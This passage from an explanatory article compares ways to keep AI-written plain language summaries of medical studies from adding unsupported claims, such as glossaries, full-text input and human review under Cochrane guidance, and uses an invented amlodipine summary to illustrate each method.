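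Retrieval may make additions more accurate without reducing their number. An encyclopedia article on amlodipine would probably mention that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes. A model that retrieved it might then mention stroke prevention in its summary of a trial that didn't measure strokes.

A medical glossary carries less risk of unsupported additions because it mostly explains words. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Diagnostic Feedback for Iterative Plain Language Summary Generation* (Arias Russi, Salazar Lara and Manrique, 2025) uses a glossary of 20,637 terms with plain alternatives from 11 dictionaries. About 90% of the terms come from two lists of cancer terms and cancer drugs, so the glossary is less useful for other diseases.

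The glossary is part of a system of 14 "agents", each with its own prompt. Some extract information from the abstract, and others assemble, edit or evaluate the draft. Arias Russi and colleagues compared this system with a single detailed prompt on 100 Cochrane abstracts. They also tested a version without the glossary, in which an agent evaluated the draft up to ten times. Of the six models they tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed a valid comparison of all three designs.

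| Summaries | AlignScore against the abstract | Reading level (US grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one detailed prompt | 0.782 | 8.3 |
| Gemini, agents with glossary | 0.791 | 8.6 |
| Gemini, agents with repeated evaluation | 0.799 | 9.4 |
| Cochrane's human-written summaries | 0.755 | 11.4 |

The differences between the three designs are small, and Arias Russi and colleagues, who did no significance tests, call their results inconclusive. The human summaries scored lowest, probably because they add background. The agents' slightly higher scores could therefore come from making fewer false claims or from adding fewer explanations. The glossary version also used a lot of compute, about 100,000 tokens per abstract.

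The system's check for invented content has a weakness. One agent writes a section explaining the condition, which often requires knowledge from outside the abstract. The evaluating agent later compares the draft with what the earlier agents wrote, so if the first agent gets the cause of a disease wrong, the draft will match its output and the evaluating agent will miss the error.

### Giving the model the full paper

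A model given the full paper could take background and details missing from the abstract from it instead of inventing them. *Abstracts or full text?* compared abstracts and full papers as input for two small models, using articles from the PLOS journals and eLife. The eLife articles average 14,046 tokens, and their abstracts average 217.

The researchers trained each model once on abstracts and once on full articles. Abstracts gave better overall scores and made the work 4.7 times faster, but the overall score consists mostly of readability and similarity to a human summary. The three measures of consistency with the source gave mixed results, as the eLife figures show.

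| Model and input | SummaC | FENICE | LongDocFACTScore | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, abstract | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5, full article | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileLLM-Pro, abstract | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| MobileLLM-Pro, full article | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Qwen3.5 scored much higher on two of the three measures when given the full article. Its summaries were harder to read (grade 15.7, compared with 13.3), so it may have copied more. On the PLOS articles, Qwen3.5 again did better on two measures with the full text, while MobileLLM-Pro did worse on all three.

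These results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use, because both models have only about a billion parameters and may handle long documents poorly. The paper cites a study by Basu and colleagues in which a model with eight billion parameters did better on several measures after training on full eLife articles.

The full paper is useful for checking a summary, even one the model wrote from the abstract, because it shows what the researchers measured.

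### Putting a person in charge

In *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024) looked at what a person would have to correct. They gave Claude 2, a model from 2023, the executive summaries of ten evidence reviews from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and had it summarize each review. Executive summaries are longer than abstracts. One researcher compared each of Claude 2's summaries with the executive summary, and a second checked the assessment.

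Three of the ten plain-language summaries reported the results accurately and four had minor errors. The other three each had a major error, giving a total number of participants that was not in the executive summary.

The prompts may have encouraged unsupported additions. Claude 2's first drafts were short, so Ovelman and colleagues sent a second prompt asking for more information. If a draft lacked the number of studies and patients, they asked for those too. For three reviews, the executive summary contained no total, so Claude 2 should have said that the total was missing. The researchers suggest telling the model not to predict a number that the text doesn't report, but they did not test this.

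Cochrane's template could also lead to unsupported additions. Its suggested wording has blanks for the cause of the condition, the number of studies, the number of people and how long the studies lasted. A person can look these up in the review, but a model that has only the abstract may fill a blank with something plausible. A prompt based on the template should therefore let the model leave out what it can't find.

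In Cochrane's guidance for human writers, Pitcher and colleagues tell writers to read the review's abstract, tables of main findings and background section before they start. The key messages and findings must be the same as those in the review. They also encourage writers to ask the review's authors whether they agree with the choice of key messages, and to have someone else read the draft. The *Plain language summaries* page in Cochrane's style manual directs authors to this guidance.

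The problems found in a draft summary depend partly on who reads it. A review author should notice at once if the summary credits a drug with an outcome nobody measured, which a patient may miss. Patients are still useful readers because they can say whether an explanation, such as that of a placebo, is clear, and a review author may not notice that a sentence is hard to follow.

This check is still needed when the original article has been peer reviewed. Becaris Publishing's *Plain language summaries*, a page on standalone summaries, explains that reviewers have already examined the original article for scientific accuracy and that reviewers of the summary consider readability and understanding. But the original article's reviewers could not have checked a definition or a cause that first appeared in the summary.

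Human checking takes time, and researchers have not established how well it catches unsupported additions. For the trial by Devane and colleagues, people worked with a language model to produce the AI-assisted summaries. The trial's protocol, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, lists comprehension, readability, quality of information, safety and trustworthiness as outcomes, but does not include a count of unsupported claims that people removed or missed. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues recommend that authors generate new versions until they get a suitable one, edit the output, or do both. Editing seems safer, because an author who chooses among several drafts may pick the one that reads best rather than the most accurate one.

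### Showing readers what is background

Cochrane's template already partly separates explanation from findings, with headings such as "What is epilepsy?" for background and "What did we find?" for results.

The separation is weakest in the key messages, which come first and may be all that some people read. One of Pitcher and colleagues' own examples is from a review of the accuracy of rapid tests for strep throat. According to the first key message, the studies suggest that the tests can detect the infection, "leading to early and appropriate treatment with antibiotics". This wording presents earlier treatment as part of what the studies suggest. Earlier treatment is a plausible benefit of an accurate test, but measuring accuracy doesn't show that children get treated earlier.

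A writer can also mark an addition within the sentence, as in "Doctors already know that high blood pressure can cause strokes, but this study did not look at strokes," or use a visible label or a different color for material from outside the study. Labels and colors would be easy to add when software has already sorted the sentences, but they would repeat the software's mistakes.

None of the studies described here compared marked additions with unmarked ones. The quiz by Myint and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that marking helps, because its extra sentence attributed the explanation to the researchers and still led students to mistake a correlation for a causal analysis. Stating what a study did not measure might work better than labeling the explanation, but that also needs testing.

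### One summary under each method

The following invented summary of the amlodipine trial contains a definition, a causal claim and a piece of advice:

> High blood pressure means that blood pushes too hard against the walls of the arteries. In this study, amlodipine lowered blood pressure, so fewer people had strokes. If you have high blood pressure, ask your doctor for amlodipine.

The table shows what each method would probably do with the three additions if it worked as intended.

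| Method | Definition | "So fewer people had strokes" | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the abstract only | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Medical glossary | Supports it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Retrieval from an encyclopedia | Supports it | May seem to support it | May seem to support it |
| Checking against the full paper | May support it | Catches it | Catches it, unless the paper gives the same advice |
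| A person following Cochrane's guidance | Keeps it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Separate headings | Marks it as background | Misses it | Misses it |

A summary that only rephrases the abstract leaves out all three additions, but the reader also loses the definition. Retrieval can let too much through, because a reference work would support the general medicine behind all three additions, and a careless check could then approve the whole summary.

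A person would keep the definition and remove the other two additions only by following Cochrane's guidance and looking up which outcomes the researchers had measured. Someone relying on medical knowledge alone might leave in the sentence about strokes because it is close to something true. The ban on recommendations makes the advice easier to catch, since the checker doesn't have to decide whether it is good advice.

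Headings would not help with the causal claim, because it describes what happened in the study and would appear under "What did we find?" The writer has to split it into a general fact and a result:

> **What is high blood pressure?** High blood pressure means that blood pushes too hard against the walls of the arteries. It makes a stroke more likely. **What did we find?** Over eight weeks, blood pressure fell more in people who took amlodipine than in people who took a dummy pill. The study did not look at strokes.

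Of these four sentences, the abstract supports only the one about blood pressure falling. Even the warning that the study did not look at strokes is an unsupported addition, because the abstract doesn't mention strokes and the writer would need the full paper to be sure.
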